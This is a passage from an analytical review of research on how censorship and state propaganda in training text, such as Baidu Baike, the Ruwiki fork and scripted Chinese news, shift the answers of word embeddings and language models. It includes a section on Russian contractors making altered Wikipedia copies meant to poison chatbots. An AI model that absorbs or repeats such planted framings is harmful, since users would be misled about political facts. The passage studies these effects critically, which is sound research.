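| Democracy | − | −0.50 (0.05) | −0.56 (0.03) | −0.40 (0.09) | −0.97 (<0.01) |
| Elections | − | −0.27 (0.13) | −0.33 (0.05) | −0.43 (0.04) | −0.91 (<0.01) |
| Collective action | − | −0.66 (<0.01) | −0.09 (0.34) | −0.81 (<0.01) | −0.10 (0.34) |
| Denounced figures | − | −0.91 (<0.01) | +0.50 (0.99) | +0.44 (0.91) | −0.06 (0.41) |
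| Social control | + | +0.70 (0.04) | +0.68 (0.01) | +0.82 (0.01) | +0.58 (0.03) |
| Surveillance | + | +0.09 (0.32) | +0.73 (<0.01) | +0.31 (0.06) | +0.84 (<0.01) |
| Communist Party | + | +1.05 (0.02) | +1.39 (<0.01) | +1.39 (<0.01) | +1.22 (<0.01) |
| Historical events | + | +0.14 (0.19) | +0.27 (0.01) | +0.29 (0.08) | +0.22 (0.04) |
| Praised figures | + | +0.59 (<0.01) | +1.17 (<0.01) | +1.51 (<0.01) | +1.29 (<0.01) |

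Of the 20 comparisons between Baidu Baike and Wikipedia, 18 have the expected sign, and 14 of those have a p-value of 0.05 or less. Chance alone would produce about one p-value that low. The difference is largest for the Party. Democracy, social control and praised leaders also differ in the expected direction on both lists of attribute words.

Other results depend on the word list. Words for freedom score −0.62 against the propaganda words and +0.06 against the evaluative words, while words for collective action score −0.66 and −0.09. Compared with Wikipedia, Baidu Baike associates freedom and protest more with instability and decline, but not with bad things in general. This would fit a propaganda message that protest leads to disorder. The gap between the lists could also come from noise in the sentiment dictionary, although that dictionary showed large differences for surveillance that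 did not show up with the propaganda words.

The weak results for historical events may come from the choice of events. The list combines the Long March, which the Party celebrates, with the Great Leap Forward, the Cultural Revolution and the crackdown of June 1989. There was little reason to expect all of these to move in the same direction.

The *People's Daily* mostly differs from Wikipedia in the same ways as Baidu Baike does. On the evaluative words, its gaps for democracy (−0.97) and elections (−0.91) are much larger than Baidu Baike's (−0.56 and −0.33). If state control causes the difference, a Party newspaper should be further from Wikipedia than an encyclopedia written by members of the public. But some of the extra distance could come from the way newspapers use words.

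### The people whom the Party denounces

The strangest result was for people whom the Party denounces, which should have been the simplest category. In Baidu Baike, their associations were much less favourable on the propaganda words (−0.91) but more favourable on the evaluative words (+0.50). In the *People's Daily*, both signs were reversed.

Yang and Roberts suggest that censorship left too little text about these people for their vectors to form clear associations. To check this, they took 18 of the figures and counted the pages that linked to each one in both encyclopedias. Wikipedia had more of these pages for two thirds of the figures, even though it is by far the smaller encyclopedia.

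Lack of text is a plausible explanation, but it accounts for the numbers only with a further assumption. The p-value of 0.99 for the +0.50 difference comes from a test for a negative difference. The same test for a positive difference would give roughly 0.01, so the result is evidence of a positive difference. Omission could still explain it if the names have negative associations in Wikipedia, which articles about arrests and prison sentences might well produce. A name with hardly any associations in Baidu Baike would score near zero, which is higher than a negative Wikipedia score. Baidu Baike would then seem kinder to dissidents only because it contains less about what happened to them. The published tables give only the differences between sources, so readers can't check whether Wikipedia's own scores were negative.

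The −0.91 may partly reflect the names' rarity. *Regional Negative Bias in Word Embeddings Predicts Racial Animus* (2022) finds that association scores for names vary with the names' frequency. It cites earlier work in which this correlation was high for names unique to ethnic minorities. The proposed reason is that people use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to group words of similar frequency. Censorship that made a name rare could therefore move it closer to negative words even if nobody had written anything hostile. This effect might be stronger for the propaganda list, where several positive words, such as "development", are very common and some negative ones are rare literary idioms.

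The category also mixes people the Party has denounced at length with people censors would rather no one discussed. Five of its 21 names are in the first group, which consists of Lin Biao, Mao's one-time chosen successor, and the Gang of Four, the political faction that the Party blames for much of the Cultural Revolution. Official text about them is not scarce. Most of the others, including Liu Xiaobo, Ai Weiwei and the Hong Kong activist Joshua Wong, are in the second group. Comparing the two groups would have been a good way to separate the effects of propaganda from those of omission, but Yang and Roberts report only one average for the whole category.

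### The headline test

A difference between embeddings might not affect the software that uses them. *Regional Negative Bias in Word Embeddings Predicts Racial Animus* cites research in which bias scores for embeddings did not meaningfully correlate with bias in the applications built on them. Yang and Roberts therefore built an application, a classifier that labels news headlines as positive or negative.

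For training, the researchers took 5,000 headlines at random from a standard collection of Chinese news on subjects from sport to farming. Two native speakers labelled each headline independently, and the researchers resolved any disagreements. Removing duplicates left 4,984. For testing, they searched Google News in July and August 2020 for headlines containing the target words, and labelled 12,628 of these in the same way. The main results leave out neutral headlines, which were harder to classify, and use 2,642 training headlines and 9,204 test headlines.

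The researchers then trained three types of classifier with each set of embeddings. The two simpler types, Naive Bayes and a support vector machine, used the average of each headline's word vectors. The third, TextCNN, is a small neural network. Classifiers of the same type used the same labelled examples and method, and differed only in the source of their embeddings.

Overall accuracy was almost the same with either set of embeddings. The three types scored 76.8, 77.1 and 82.8 per cent with Baidu Baike's embeddings, and 76.3, 76.7 and 81.6 per cent with Wikipedia's. A developer who compared only accuracy would have had a slight reason to prefer the censored source and would not have seen any political difference.

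The errors differed by subject. The human coders labelled the headline "Tsai Ing-wen: Hope Hong Kong Can Enjoy Democracy as Taiwan Does" positive, as did the Naive Bayes classifier with Wikipedia's embeddings, but the same classifier with Baidu Baike's embeddings labelled it negative. The Baidu Baike version also labelled "Communist Tyranny: The Truth about Chinese Involvement in the Korean War" positive. But it did better than the Wikipedia version on a headline about whether freedom was to blame for cancel culture, where only the Baidu Baike version matched the human coders' negative label.

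Yang and Roberts estimated how much more positive the labels became within each category when the embeddings came from Baidu Baike. Their statistical model allows for some target words attracting more errors than others. It uses the gap between the predicted label and the human one, but both classifiers labelled the same headlines, so the human label cancels out and the result is the average difference between the two sets of predictions. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on whether the human coders judged the test headlines correctly.

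The coefficients for freedom were −0.13 with Naive Bayes, −0.06 with the support vector machine and −0.04 with TextCNN. If negative counts as 0 and positive as 1, a coefficient of −0.13 means 13 fewer positive labels per 100 headlines. Democracy, elections and collective action also had negative coefficients with all three classifiers, and 10 of the 12 coefficients for these four categories had p-values of 0.05 or less. Headlines about praised leaders were rated 0.06 more positive with each classifier. The differences for freedom and democracy were larger with embeddings from the *People's Daily*.

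There was little or no difference for social control, surveillance, the Party and historical events. With Naive Bayes, historical events scored 0.04 more negative (p = 0.04), the opposite of what Yang and Roberts had expected, although they say that the results for these four categories do not contradict their expectations.

The null result for the Party is the most informative of these, because the Party had the largest difference in the association test. Its effect size was more than 1 in that test, but its coefficient in the headline test was between 0.01 and 0.03. Freedom showed the opposite pattern, with no difference on the evaluative words but a consistent one in the headlines. The association test found real differences between the sources, but it was a poor guide to how large they would be when the embeddings were used for a task.

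The results are also less robust for TextCNN, the best classifier. When the researchers included neutral headlines, the simpler classifiers still gave more negative labels for freedom, democracy and collective action. TextCNN's coefficients for freedom, democracy, elections and collective action shrank to between 0.00 and −0.03, and none had a p-value below 0.12. Its result for praised leaders held up, at +0.08. Yang and Roberts describe their conclusions as largely intact, which is accurate for the simpler classifiers but overstates the TextCNN results.

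This experiment resembles language model training on a very small scale, with the embeddings corresponding to pretraining and the labelled headlines to fine-tuning. Identical fine-tuning did not remove the difference between the two encyclopedias' embeddings, probably because few of the general news headlines concerned democracy or protest, so the classifiers had to rely on the vectors. Fine-tuning a language model might remove such a difference because it changes the model's weights, whereas Naive Bayes and the support vector machine leave the vectors unchanged.

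Correcting the embeddings would also be difficult. Researchers removing gender stereotypes can aim for a clear target, such as making "nurse" equally close to "man" and "woman", but as Yang and Roberts point out, nobody knows what an unbiased association for democracy or surveillance would look like. They suggest that an unbiased corpus would be one that excluded no ideas in advance, but admit that it is hard to work out afterwards what is missing.

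### How much of the difference is due to censorship

The two encyclopedias differ in much more than censorship. Li, Zhao and colleagues trained embeddings on 745 million tokens from Baidu Baike but only 223 million from Wikipedia, and more text usually gives better vectors. On their semantic analogies, which have no particular political content, Baidu Baike's embeddings scored 33 per cent and Wikipedia's 24 per cent. Subject matter also had a large effect on scores. The *People's Daily* embeddings did best on geography, at 69 per cent, but scored only 2 per cent on history questions, such as which emperor belonged to which dynasty.

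Measuring word associations can itself introduce differences. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) shows that the association test can report bias where none exists if the positive and negative attribute words differ in frequency. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) examines a similar measure after shuffling a corpus's words to destroy their meaningful contexts. The scores still depended on word frequency, so part of the apparent bias came from the measure rather than the text. Official writing uses "stability" and "development" constantly, and standardising the axes was not designed to correct for this. Some of the measured difference may therefore reflect how often Baidu Baike uses certain words rather than which words it uses together.

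The authors also differ, with mainland residents writing most of Baidu Baike and people in Taiwan, Hong Kong and elsewhere writing much of the Chinese Wikipedia. The two groups would probably write about elections differently even without censorship, since some of the Wikipedia authors vote in competitive ones. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025), a guide to studying Wikipedia's neutrality, describes comparisons with Baidu Baike as "potentially trivial" because the two sites have deliberately different policies. This is a sound objection to using Baidu Baike to judge Wikipedia's neutrality, but it matters less for training data, because a model trained on Baidu Baike learns its associations whether or not they are surprising.

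Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of censorship. They argue that censorship affects who becomes an editor and what those editors know, as well as what reviewers reject, so some of the differences in authorship are themselves effects of censorship. They regard Wikipedia as the closest available approximation to an uncensored Baidu Baike. The approximation is imperfect because China's block on Wikipedia drove away mainland contributors. If they had stayed, Wikipedia might have been more like Baidu Baike, so part of the measured gap may be due to censorship's effect on Wikipedia.

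All ten published categories are political, so they don't show whether words with no political meaning, such as those for weather or cooking, also differ between the encyclopedias. If they did, the political differences would be less impressive. A more cheerful style in Baidu Baike can't explain the results alone, though, because it would give both democracy and the Party more favourable associations there, and the two moved in opposite directions.

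Text shared by the two encyclopedias may have narrowed the gap between their embeddings. *Collective Memory in the Digital Age* (2022) notes that Baidu Baike's contributors plagiarised many articles from Wikipedia, and the more text two corpora share, the more similar their embeddings should be.

It is very likely that embeddings trained on the two encyclopedias learn different political associations, and that state control causes at least part of the difference. How large a part is unknown. A better experiment would start from a single encyclopedia and change only what a censor would change.

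### The edited copy of Russian Wikipedia

Such a pair of corpora now exists in Russian. In June 2023 Vladimir Medeyko, a former director of Wikimedia Russia, launched Ruwiki as a copy of Russian Wikipedia. Ruwiki's editors then revised articles to comply with Russian law. The originals remain available, so anyone can compare the two versions sentence by sentence.

Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork*, compared about 1.9 million articles in Ruwiki, a fork of Russian Wikipedia, with the originals, using data from May to September 2023. About 97 per cent were exact copies. Ruwiki's editors had changed 33,664 articles, or 1.75 per cent, and only about half of those had changes to the text itself rather than just to references, tags or formatting. But the changed articles received 14.2 per cent of Russian Wikipedia's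 page views. The editors had changed 77.5 per cent of the articles linked to both Russia and Ukraine.

About 44 per cent of the changes concerned the invasion of Ukraine. Many reassigned territory. For example, a lake in "Kherson region, Ukraine" became one in the "Kherson region of Russia". Others removed the stated cause of an event, as in an article that had said a man was sanctioned "due to Russia's invasion of Ukraine" and was revised to say only that he was on the sanctions lists. Ruwiki's editors worked mostly during office hours, so Trokhymovych and colleagues suggest that some of them may be paid.

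Vestel and Degaetano-Ortlieb (2026), in *Modeling Linguistic Imprints of War Propaganda in a Russian Wikipedia Fork*, ranked the words in 13,048 of the changed articles by how strongly each distinguished one version from the other. About a fifth of the 50 most distinctive words in the original, including "invasion" and "aggression", referred directly to the war. Ruwiki's editors deleted these words more often than they replaced them. The replacements were phrases such as "special military operation".

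The editing has since spread. Zhuravskaya, Matter and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Censorship and Propaganda*, compared the sites twenty months after the split and found at least some change in 27 per cent of articles and heavy editing in 2.8 per cent, but Ruwiki had deleted only 0.14 per cent. The researchers conclude that its editors would rather reframe a subject than leave readers' questions unanswered. A model trained on Ruwiki would therefore be less likely to lack information about a sensitive subject, and more likely to learn an altered account of it, than one trained on Baidu Baike, where some dissidents have no entry.

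Nobody appears to have published a test of this. Trokhymovych and colleagues trained no model on Ruwiki, and Vestel and Degaetano-Ortlieb mention word embeddings only as future work. Trokhymovych and colleagues report that Ruwiki's founder announced in 2023 that its text would be used to train language models, but this doesn't show that any developer has done so. Meduza's *A useless add-on* (2025) describes a search tool in which YandexGPT, a Russian language model, uses Ruwiki's articles to answer questions and links to them. The tool gives the model the articles when a user asks a question, so the model need not have learned anything from Ruwiki during pretraining.

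Other altered copies of Wikipedia explicitly target chatbots. dev.ua's *Russian intelligence services are trying to poison artificial intelligence and Google data* summarises a Bloomberg report on 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow contractor under American, British and EU sanctions. The files describe three copies made for Armenian readers, with references to the collapse of the Soviet Union removed and fabricated accusations against local politicians added. The files are evidence of what the contractor intended, not of whether any model learned from the copies, and the contractor has an incentive to exaggerate its reach.

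Researchers could avoid most of the problems with the Chinese comparison by training embeddings on Ruwiki and on the Russian Wikipedia versions of the same articles that its editors started from. The two corpora would have nearly the same size, subject matter and original authors. Word2Vec starts from random vectors, so researchers would need to train several embeddings on each corpus and check that they differed more between corpora than between runs on the same corpus. They would also need to choose carefully which words to compare. Because 97 per cent of the 2023 articles are identical, the vector for a general word such as "freedom" might hardly change, while the vectors for "Donetsk" and "Crimea", whose articles Ruwiki's editors changed most, could change a lot.

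## How omission and repetition in training text change a language model

A language model can generate the claim that a protest caused turmoil because next-token prediction trains it on whole sentences, whereas a word embedding can only associate "protest" with "turmoil".

For each token of training text, the model incurs a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the words "The local elections were" occur 100 times in a corpus, followed by "fair" 80 times and by "rigged" 20 times. The average penalty is

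−0.8 log p(fair) − 0.2 log p(rigged)

and it is lowest when p(fair) is 0.8 and p(rigged) is 0.2. Training therefore moves the model's probabilities towards the proportions in the text, whether or not the elections were fair.

Uniform wording gives a claim a further advantage. Suppose 50 pages copy one official sentence about an election, and another 50 criticise the election, each in its own words. If all these sentences open the same way, a model trained on the pages would give the official continuation a probability of about 0.5 and each critical one about 0.01. A program that always picks the most probable continuation would produce the official sentence every time, even though the pages are evenly divided. Real models are less extreme, because they generalise across wordings of an idea and chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random. Still, Waight and colleagues expect an institution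 to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text on a subject, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in the training data and spoken mainly in one country.

Deletion alone can have a similar effect. If 50 pages contain the official sentence and 50 are critical, and censors remove 40 of the critical pages, the share of pages with the official sentence rises from 50 to 83 per cent.

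### How often a model must see a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a model's recall of a fact depends on the number of training documents about it. For a quiz question such as which city the poet Dante was born in, they used software that recognises names to count the documents mentioning both Dante and Florence. This count is rough. When the researchers read one document for each of 300 questions, 33 per cent contained the answer and another 27 per cent contained something relevant.

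BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 176 billion weights, answered 25 per cent of the questions correctly when its training text contained about 10 relevant documents per question, and more than 55 per cent when it contained about 10,000. This was not simply because questions about rare facts are harder. On another set of questions, people did best on those with the fewest relevant documents, although they had the relevant text in front of them.

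When the two names occurred together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents containing only one of them no longer predicted accuracy. This matters for censorship because a banned fact often connects two permitted subjects. A corpus may contain thousands of pages about Tiananmen Square and thousands about 1989, but very few that mention what happened in the square that year.

A correlation like this could have other causes, so Kandpal and colleagues also tried deleting documents. They trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on C4, the English web corpus. They then chose 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document they had matched to those questions, and trained a new model on the remaining 70 per cent of the corpus. The new model did much worse than the first on questions that had matched many documents. Both models did badly on questions that had matched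 only a few, and the deletion made little difference to those results.

The new model also had 30 per cent less training, which made it slightly worse overall. The researchers tried to allow for this by scoring only the questions whose documents they had deleted, but that does not separate the effect of the missing documents from the effect of less training. A third model, trained after deleting a random 30 per cent of the corpus, would have been a better control. Since the overall decline was slight, most of the drop on those questions probably came from the missing documents.

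If models learn political facts the way they learn quiz answers, censorship most damages their recall of events that people would otherwise write about often. A model would probably be unreliable about an obscure village protest even without censorship, but it would normally learn who won a Nobel Peace Prize.

Changing to another corpus may not do much to fill gaps in what a model learns. Kandpal and colleagues compared five English corpora and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between their document counts for the same facts, so a fact that was rare in one was usually rare in the others. Chinese corpora that draw on the same censored web are presumably similar. Text in other languages might fill some of the gaps, but the researchers did not test whether a model can use a fact in one language after reading it in another.

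### Models trained only on old text

Historical models are a more complete test of omission. Their developers train them from scratch on text from before a chosen date, so nearly everything later is missing. Kocur (2026) writes in *Wieszcz-XIX* that such a model has "no posterior knowledge to suppress". If it fails to describe a later event, suppression during post-training cannot be the cause.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion weights, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They collected 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia and measured how improbable several models found each description. Their unit is bits per byte:

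bits per byte = −log₂ P(description) / length in bytes

Each additional bit per byte halves the average probability the model gives to a byte of the text. In three historical models, bits per byte began to rise around the cutoff date and were higher for later events, but in a modern model they stayed roughly flat.

The researchers also asked the models what each event was and when it took place. The clearest contrast came from talkie, a model with 13 billion weights trained only on text from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). Its chat version gave the correct year and other correct details for 34.5 per cent of 719 events before the cutoff and none of 1,025 after it. TypewriterLM's best version did so for 6.2 per cent of events before its cutoff and 0.1 per cent of those after. Its failure on later events is weaker evidence of the cutoff's effect, because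 it also failed on most of the earlier ones.

Talkie's base model recalled only 2.9 per cent of the earlier events. Post-training raised this to 34.5 per cent, probably by teaching the model how to answer questions, but left recall of later events at zero. A base model's poor score can therefore understate what it has learned.

Wording also affects the scores. Luo and colleagues used a test in which a model chooses the most sensible ending to a description of an everyday activity. Rewriting the test in the style and setting of an earlier period raised TypewriterLM's score from 36.2 to 40.0 per cent and lowered a modern model's from 66.2 to 54.0 per cent. Similarly, if a question refers to an event by a name that dissidents use, the score might understate what a model has learned about the event from official text.

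Keeping facts out of the training text completely proved difficult. TypewriterLM's training text was filtered by date, but the model still gave correct information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both answers to volumes that had passed the filter because library records can date a periodical by the year its series began. A state that filters web pages is likely to miss some too, and a model can apparently learn a prominent fact from text the filter missed.

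Kocur trained three much smaller models on about 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918. In comparable sentences, the largest model's loss was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on vocabulary from after 1918 than on vocabulary of the period. For an eight-byte word, that difference makes the later word about 30 million times less probable. Two modern Polish models did not show this gap.

The Polish models also reproduce the prejudices of their time, including antisemitic statements. This suggests how omission could change a model's value judgments as well as its factual knowledge. A modern corpus includes prejudiced writing from the nineteenth century, but also a great deal of later writing that condemns it. A corpus that stops in 1918 lacks most of that criticism. Kocur did not measure how much difference this makes.

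A cutoff date removes much more than a censor does, including new words, inventions and everything written in response to later events. If censors removed every direct account of the 1989 crackdown from a Chinese corpus, text from 1990 might still refer to it indirectly, and a model might learn about it from those references. The recall scores also count only correct answers, so they do not show what a model answers when it lacks a fact.

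### Adding partisan text to a finished model

Adding text takes less computation than removing it, because researchers can keep training an existing model. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) used this method, called continued pretraining, to test the effect of partisan writing. They assembled six corpora of similar size: left-wing, centrist and right-wing text from news outlets, and the same three categories from Reddit. The centrist Reddit text came from forums that were not about politics. They trained copies of two small models on these corpora: RoBERTa, which fills in missing words, and GPT-2, which continues text.

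The researchers measured the change with the political compass test, which scores responses to 62 statements from −10 to 10 on a social scale and an economic one. For RoBERTa, they left out the verb in "I ___ with this statement" and compared the total probability of words such as "agree" with that of words such as "disagree".

Training on left-wing or right-wing text generally moved the models toward that side. RoBERTa's social score went from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03 after training on left-wing Reddit posts. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news text by 0.64. Training for longer or on more text did not push the scores to the ends of the scale.

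The researchers then fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, using identical labelled examples. On one dataset, the versions trained on left-wing and right-wing Reddit posts had almost the same overall accuracy, 88.8 and 88.3 per cent. But the left-wing version scored higher on hate speech against Black people (89.8 to 88.0), and the right-wing version scored higher on hate speech against white people (86.9 to 85.1). Yang and Roberts had found a similar pattern with news headlines, but here the difference remained even though fine-tuning could change the model's own weights.

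Feng and colleagues acknowledge that critics find the political compass statements vague and the test centred on Western debates. Their corpora also differed in subject matter, since left-wing and right-wing outlets choose different stories. Some of the shifts may therefore have come from the subjects rather than from how the outlets covered them.

### Adding scripted Chinese news

Waight and colleagues reduced this problem in their third study by matching documents. They started with about a million articles that 46 Chinese newspapers published between 2012 and 2022. Earlier research had classified 5.6 per cent of these as scripted by the state. They tried to pair each scripted article in their sample with an unscripted one from the same year, of similar length and on the same broad topic. They dropped 6,034 scripted articles that had no match, which left 41,517 pairs.

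The unscripted articles also came from newspapers under state control, so the comparison is between two kinds of controlled news. For a third corpus, the researchers took ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX, excluded any with a similarity above 0.1 to state-coordinated media, and matched the remaining pages to the scripted articles by length only. The 0.1 limit was stricter than the 0.2 they had used to count matches.

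They gave each corpus to a separate copy of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion weights and very little Chinese in its original training text. To save computation, they used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. If W is a table of weights with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, the corrected table is

W + BA

where B has 5,000 rows and 32 columns, and A has 32 rows and 5,000 columns. The training then has to set 320,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

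The researchers saved a version of each model after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000. Each example, which they also call a document, was at most 512 tokens long. The corpus has fewer than 64,000 articles, so some articles must have supplied several examples or been used more than once. The first 6,400 examples contained at most 3.3 million tokens, which is very little for pretraining.

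Every saved version then received the same short post-training on 6,706 general requests and answers, mostly in English. The baseline, a copy of Llama 2 with no additional Chinese text, received the same training. The models answered 144 questions about China in Chinese, such as whether its courts are fair and whether the former leader Jiang Zemin did more good than harm. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with the baseline's and picked the one more favourable to China's government.

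After training on 6,400 scripted examples, the model won almost 80 per cent of these comparisons. A model no different from the baseline would win about half. Unscripted news and ordinary web text also made the answers more favourable than the baseline's, but by less.

A win rate counts a slightly warmer tone the same as a complete reversal, so it does not show how far the answers moved. The answers to "Is China an autocracy?" show this better. The three versions with added text were each trained on 64,000 examples.

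| Text added to Llama 2 | Answer, translated from Chinese |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | China is "an autocratic country" with power concentrated in the central government |
| Scripted news | China is "not an autocratic country" and its socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy" |
| Unscripted state news | China is "not an autocratic country" but a unitary socialist state with a hybrid political system |
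| Ordinary Chinese web text | China is "an autocratic state" whose government the Communist Party leads |

The version trained on scripted news repeated the Party's description of China's political system. The version trained on unscripted news also denied that China is an autocracy, so scripting changed the answer to this question only in degree.

The scripted news stands out less in another published example, which asked whether local elections in China are fair and just. The baseline already said they were to a certain extent. The scripted version said they were, and praised the government for punishing misconduct. The version trained on unscripted news agreed they were fair but mentioned problems, including that candidates need government approval. The version trained on ordinary web text called the elections fair and said that China has a multi-party system, which is misleading because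 the smaller legal parties accept the Communist Party's leadership. Excluding recognisable state wording from the training text did not produce a more critical answer.

GPT-4o also rated each answer without comparing it to the baseline, and scripted news again had the largest effect. The results were similar with smaller LoRA corrections, and the researchers reached the same conclusions when they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model. But the effect weakened for all three corpora when they translated the post-training examples into Chinese. Commercial chat models usually receive post-training in several languages, so the main result may overstate how much of the effect would remain in them.

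The scripted news was in simplified Chinese, but its effect spread to other languages. It was strongest in traditional Chinese, then Japanese, then Korean, which share progressively fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. Traditional Chinese uses many of the same characters, and Japanese uses Chinese characters alongside its own scripts. Vietnamese was less affected, although it has many words of Chinese origin, and it uses the Latin alphabet. This suggests that shared written symbols mattered more than shared word origins. Answers in English also became more favourable to China, but less so than answers in Chinese.

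### What the matched comparison isolates

The comparison between Baidu Baike and Wikipedia could not separate censorship from differences in authors, subject matter and the amount of text. In the Llama 2 experiment, the scripted and unscripted articles came from the same newspapers and years, in equal numbers. Both copies of the model started with the same weights, were trained on articles with the same sequence of topics, years and lengths, and had the same post-training. The difference between their answers is therefore much better evidence about the effect of scripting than the encyclopedia comparison is.

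The matching was still coarse. Waight and colleagues combined 110 topics into broad categories such as local politics or business and finance, so a scripted article about a Party congress could have been paired with an unscripted one about a city council. The first is more likely to praise national leaders. The published uncertainty intervals reflect only variation between questions, many of which are close variants built from the same templates. The intervals do not cover how much the result would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

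None of the three corpora represents uncensored reporting. The ordinary web text lacked recognisable state wording, but most of its writers had probably worked under the same censorship, and it covered different subjects from the news articles. Its favourable effect might come from censorship, from national feeling among Chinese writers, or from making a weak Chinese model more fluent. Fluency probably isn't the whole reason, because the added text had much less effect on answers about other countries. A fourth corpus of independent Chinese-language reporting on the same events, perhaps from Taiwan, would have helped separate these explanations.

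The timing of the training is a larger limitation. The state news was the last raw text the model was trained on, and later examples tend to affect a model's weights more than earlier ones. Waight and colleagues therefore regard the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism, not a copy of commercial training. They repeat this caution in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a Good Authority article for general readers. In a commercial corpus, the same articles would be mixed with billions of other pages, and their effect could be much smaller.

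The experiment might also understate the effect. Llama 2 had already learned about China from a largely English corpus, which included accounts that Chinese censors do not control, before it was trained on the scripted news. A model that had never seen those accounts might adopt the official one more readily. The experiment does not show which of the two errors is larger.

Work on historical language gives some evidence that later training does not replace what a model learned first. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2025) compares five small models, each trained from scratch on 10 million tokens from a different period, with larger existing models fine-tuned on the same text. The fine-tuned models leaked information between periods in a way that the models trained from scratch did not. Similarly, training Llama 2 further on official news does not give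 it the gaps in knowledge of a model pretrained on censored text.

Testing those gaps would require training models from scratch with and without the censored material, which few researchers can afford to do with large models. Another version could replace the deleted text with official articles, to separate the effect of omission from that of propaganda. Small models would be much cheaper. Kocur trained all three Polish models, the largest with 349 million weights, for about $104. Models that small would be poor at answering questions, but researchers could still compare the probabilities they assign to official and independent accounts of the same event.

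## Comparing one model's answers across languages and scripts

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model without its Chinese text, but they can ask it the same question in Chinese and in English. Both answers come from the same weights and the same company, so a difference between them might be due to the text from which the model learned each language, but not to the identity of the developer.

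In training, Chinese tokens mostly appear alongside other Chinese tokens, so a model's answers in Chinese should depend more on Chinese pages than its answers in English do. This fits Waight and colleagues' Llama 2 experiment, in which scripted news changed the answers in Chinese more than those in English.

A gap between languages may suggest that censored text influenced the model, but it isn't proof. Languages also differ in who writes in them and about what, and a developer may have post-trained the model more thoroughly in one than in another. The method can also miss a slant the model has absorbed if it affects both languages equally.

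### One language in two scripts

Translation is a problem for such comparisons, and Ahmed and colleagues avoided most of it by comparing the mainland's Simplified characters with the Traditional ones of Taiwan and Hong Kong. A sentence can have the same words and grammar in both scripts, but many characters have different computer codes, so the model receives different tokens. In the Chinese for "Tell me about Taiwan", four of the nine characters differ.

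The study tested seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta with requests of this form between November 2024 and January 2025. The requests covered 1,147 sensitive subjects: 582 keywords that trigger censorship on Chinese platforms, 500 political prisoners and 65 subjects chosen by hand. A control set contained 491 ordinary nouns. Each model received every request ten times in each script.

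One published example is a pair of ChatGPT answers about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in north-west China. The answer in Simplified characters described their language, farming and festivals, and ended by mentioning "some tense relations" with the Han majority. The answer in Traditional characters said that the Chinese government was committing genocide against them. The researchers chose this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such contrasts were.

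They used four measures. They counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". They ran a sentiment model on the remaining answers and added its positive and negative scores to get an "opinion" score, because they reasoned that censorship suppresses both kinds of opinion. They trained a classifier to detect answers that resembled censored text. Finally, they trained embeddings on the answers and measured how close each subject was to 70 positive and 70 negative adjectives.

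The table shows the results for requests made in Chinese. "Yes" means a statistically significant difference in the direction the researchers predicted, and "nouns too" means the difference also appeared for the ordinary nouns.

| Model | Refusals, Traditional | Refusals, Simplified | Traditional answers more opinionated | Simplified answers more like censored text | Traditional embeddings more opinionated |
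|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 524 | 726 | Yes, nouns too | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o mini | 282 | 220 | Yes | No | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4,392 | 2,665 | Yes, nouns too | Yes | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 677 | 905 | No | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.2 | 267 | 237 | No | Yes, nouns too | No |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1,511 | 1,078 | Yes | No | Yes, nouns too |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2,182 | 2,019 | No | No | Yes, nouns too |

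Five of the seven models refused more often in Traditional characters, the script with less censored text in the training data. Ahmed and colleagues count a significant difference in either direction as evidence of "censorship bias", their term for the effect of training on censored text. That standard seems too lenient, because refusals usually come from post-training and the category with the most refusals was sexual subjects. The counts probably reflect safety training more than politics.

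The other three measures give 21 results, of which 11 are significant. Five of those differences also appeared for ordinary nouns, so six appeared only for sensitive subjects. None of the six came from Llama 3.2 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers conclude that every model showed evidence of censorship bias, but they reach that conclusion by also counting the refusals, the differences that appeared for ordinary nouns, and a second set of tests with requests in English.

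Even the six differences are hard to interpret. The researchers show their sizes only in charts, and with more than 11,000 answers per script, a very small difference can be statistically significant. Their tests also treat ten answers about the same subject as independent, which makes the p-values too small. Testing directly whether the gap was larger for sensitive subjects than for nouns would have been more informative than testing each set separately.

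The most persuasive result, which the table leaves out, is that in every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answers about Xi Jinping, the Communist Party and similar subjects were on average more positive in Simplified characters, while answers about political prisoners were more positive in Traditional ones. A general difference in tone between the scripts would shift both groups of answers in the same direction. Ahmed and colleagues report no significance tests for this pattern, but it is much closer to what censorship should produce than a difference in overall opinion is.

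### What the classifier recognises

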